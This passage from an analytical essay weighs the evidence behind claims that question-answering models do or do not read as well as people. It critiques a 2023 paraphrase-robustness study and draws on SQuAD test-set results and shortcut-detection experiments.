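Wu and colleagues are more confident in their abstract than in their discussion of the errors. In the discussion, they write that models "might mostly rely" on matching words and that the study may underestimate how robust the models are. In the abstract, they write that the results "demonstrate" that systems are far from real understanding.

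Step 1 needs a human score on the same questions, and the 2023 study doesn't have one for its final 158 questions. The crowdworkers' score of 91.2 can't be used instead, because they never saw a reworded passage. People would probably do well on competent paraphrases, but some of the study's passages are too badly translated to answer from.

Step 2 is true of the 158 questions because they come from one model's failures, but it is mostly false of the full back-translated sets. RoBERTa-large's exact match on reworded passages was above the crowdworkers' 82.3 for nine of the twelve pivot languages, and its F1 was above their 91.2 for six. By Alibaba's 2018 standard, the model was still superhuman after most of the rewordings. That comparison isn't fair to people, who would also have found the surviving questions easier than average. But it shows that the drop on ordinary paraphrases is too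 small to overturn the 2018 claim by itself, and the practised readers' 95.1 is stronger evidence against it.

Step 3 has some support, since models often pick a wrong answer that sits near the question's words. But a model that understood the passage imperfectly would also fail on some rewordings. Testing a model on many accurate paraphrases of the same passage could help distinguish the two explanations. A model that relies on matching words should fail mainly on the versions that separate the question's words from the answer, while the failures of a model that is just unreliable should be scattered more evenly. Wu and colleagues already have up to twelve versions of each passage, so they could try this once someone had removed the mistranslations.

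Step 4 goes furthest beyond the evidence. Someone who misreads one recipe in twenty can still read recipes, and people also lost several points when researchers altered passages in other ways. DeBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 65 of the 158 reworded questions, even though the set was built from another model's failures. A model with no understanding would be unlikely to do that, unless word matching happens to work on those 65. "Understanding" also has no agreed threshold, so a test score can't show that a model falls short of it. Most users need to know how often the model gets facts wrong that people get right, and a score can measure that.

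### Claiming too little

Researchers who dislike hype can overstate the failures of language systems. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman warns against presenting the failures of old models, or failures on selected questions, as the state of the field.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, cite Gan and Ng among the studies showing that SQuAD models are "not robust to paraphrases". In Gan and Ng's experiments, BERT lost 3.5% of its F1 on ordinary paraphrased questions and 29.3% on 56 questions rewritten to mislead a model. A reader who sees only the citation would probably imagine a drop closer to 29.3%.

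Wu and colleagues call the six encoder models in their 2023 study "state-of-the-art", but those models were already two to four years old. The only large language model they tested was GPT-3.5-turbo, on questions that RoBERTa-large had failed. Their later study of Wikipedia edits included many newer language models, and the average loss on SQuAD's own questions was under 1%. Citing the 41% drop as a fact about today's systems is the mistake that Bowman describes.

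The opposite reply is that a model that fails on questions people find easy isn't superhuman, whatever its average score. On this view, it doesn't matter how the researchers found the failures. The 53 valid examples from their human check would be enough, because people could answer all of them and RoBERTa-large answered none correctly.

This reply works against the strongest reading of the 2018 headlines, that machines now read better than people in general, but not against the claim that a model has a higher average score. A model can fail on some passages and still have the higher average, just as Deep Blue lost a game to Kasparov in 1997 and still won the match. If human-level reading allowed no failures, most people wouldn't qualify either, since each of them misses questions that others answer.

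The reply is more convincing when it is about the kind of error. A tired person might also mix up the years of Tappan's and Willard's deaths, as RoBERTa-large did, but a user can't tell from the model's high average when to expect this. For someone deciding whether to check a system's answers, a few unpredictable errors may matter more than a one-point lead over crowdworkers.

### New questions on familiar and unfamiliar text

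Miller and colleagues provide a better comparison of models and people, because they tested both on questions selected without using a model. They collected four new test sets with almost the same procedure as SQuAD's. The passages came from other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then ran more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

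| Reader | SQuAD F1 | New Wikipedia F1 | Amazon F1 | Loss on Amazon, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 (a variant) | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

On the new Wikipedia passages, XLNet again tied with the researchers. The models' skill therefore carried over to new articles, and they had not simply become tuned to the old test through years of repeated use. This is evidence against the view that the SQuAD scores were meaningless.

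The tie disappeared on other kinds of text. Averaged over all the models, F1 fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while the researchers' scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The model averages include many old and weak systems, but even BERT-large's score fell 8.9 points more than people's did on Amazon.

These results come from new passages on other subjects rather than paraphrases, but they do suggest that models depend more than people on the style of text they were trained on. The reason for the drop is unclear. In hand-labelled samples, about a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed general knowledge to connect their wording with the passage's, compared with 8% on SQuAD. But adjusting for the kinds of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop.

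XLNet equalled practised readers on Wikipedia but was much less dependable on newspaper articles, where it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match. Similar models, including XLNet-123, lost far less. The much larger fall in exact match suggests that many of XLNet's answers were nearly right but had a word too many or too few. Converting unusual characters to standard ones didn't fix the problem.

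Training on more varied data helped in one case. Delphi, a model that Longpre and colleagues trained on six datasets, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon. It still scored well below the researchers, and many other models trained on the same mixture improved little or not at all. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show how today's language models compare with people.

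### What a model can do without reading properly

Sen and Saffari looked for signs that models were taking shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 and four other datasets, then damaged the questions, passages or training data to see how much scores fell.

Their clearest evidence for word matching comes from undamaged questions. When a larger share of a question's words also appeared in the passage, more models answered the answerable questions correctly, but fewer recognised that an unanswerable question had no answer. Shared words therefore seem to make models more likely to give an answer, whether or not there is one. This supports step 3 of the argument from paraphrase without any rewording or selection by failure, though questions with more shared words may also differ in other ways.

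Some of the other results are less damaging than they look:

| Change | F1 of the SQuAD model |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6 |
| Passage sentences in random order | 70.5 |
| Only the first half of each question | 36.4 |
| Only the first word | 22.8 |
| No question at all | 49.5 |
| A filler word added, as in "Who really was the Norse leader" | 69.5 |

The score of 49.5 without any question is about what a model would get by always declining to answer, because about half of SQuAD 2.0's development questions are unanswerable. Sen and Saffari attribute most of the rise from 22.8 to success on unanswerable questions.

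Shuffling the sentences also proves little about the model. Most SQuAD questions can be answered from one sentence, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that only 13.6% of their sample required more. A person could probably answer most of the questions from the shuffled passages too. The test mainly shows that SQuAD's questions rarely depend on how a passage fits together, which limits what a high score can mean.

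In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced 90% of the training answers with random strings from the same passages. The model still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, down from 78.5. They infer that some test questions must be trivial. But roughly 8,700 training questions kept their correct answers, and a model already trained on English text could have learned something from them.

The filler words are the closest thing here to a paraphrase. Adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" lowered the SQuAD model's score by 6.1 points without changing the question's meaning. RoBERTa-large lost less than that on most of the back-translated sets, but BERT-base is a smaller model, and SQuAD 2.0 also lets it go wrong by declining to answer.

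A model can also behave correctly by using a shortcut. When Sen and Saffari negated the questions, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader", the SQuAD model almost never gave the original answer. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, so the model could have learned to decline whenever it saw those letters, without understanding the negation. Models trained on the other datasets lacked such a strong cue and often gave the original answer.

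None of these experiments included people, so they can't show how far the models were from reading as people do. But they help explain how a model can match the average human score on SQuAD while relying partly on methods that people wouldn't need.

### Judging a claim of human-level reading

The same questions apply whether someone claims that machines read better than people or that they hardly read at all. Here they are with the answers for the 2023 study's conclusion:

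| Question to ask | The 2023 study |
|---|---|
| Did people and models answer the same questions, with the same marking? | No. People answered a sample of 247, marked leniently by hand, and models answered the final 158, marked by program. |
| How good was the human baseline? | There is no human score for the final set, with either wording. |
| Who or what chose the questions? | One model's failures, filtered by another model. |
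| Can the questions still be answered? | An estimated 69% are valid, and possibly far fewer. |
| What happens on questions nobody selected? | RoBERTa-large lost 1.6% to 4.7% of its F1 for eight of the twelve languages. There are no such results for the other five encoder models. |
| Which models does the result cover? | Six encoder models introduced by 2021, and GPT-3.5-turbo in a smaller test. |
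| Does the conclusion go beyond the task? | Yes, from picking spans in translated Wikipedia paragraphs to "real language understanding". |

The study supports the narrower conclusion that several encoder models probably share weaknesses on reworded passages whose questions people can still answer. To say that the models are "far away" from human reading, Wu and colleagues would need to know how well people do on the same questions. Miller and colleagues measured the gap between models and people for a different change of text. The gap was close to zero for the best models on new Wikipedia articles, and about 11 points for BERT-large on product reviews.
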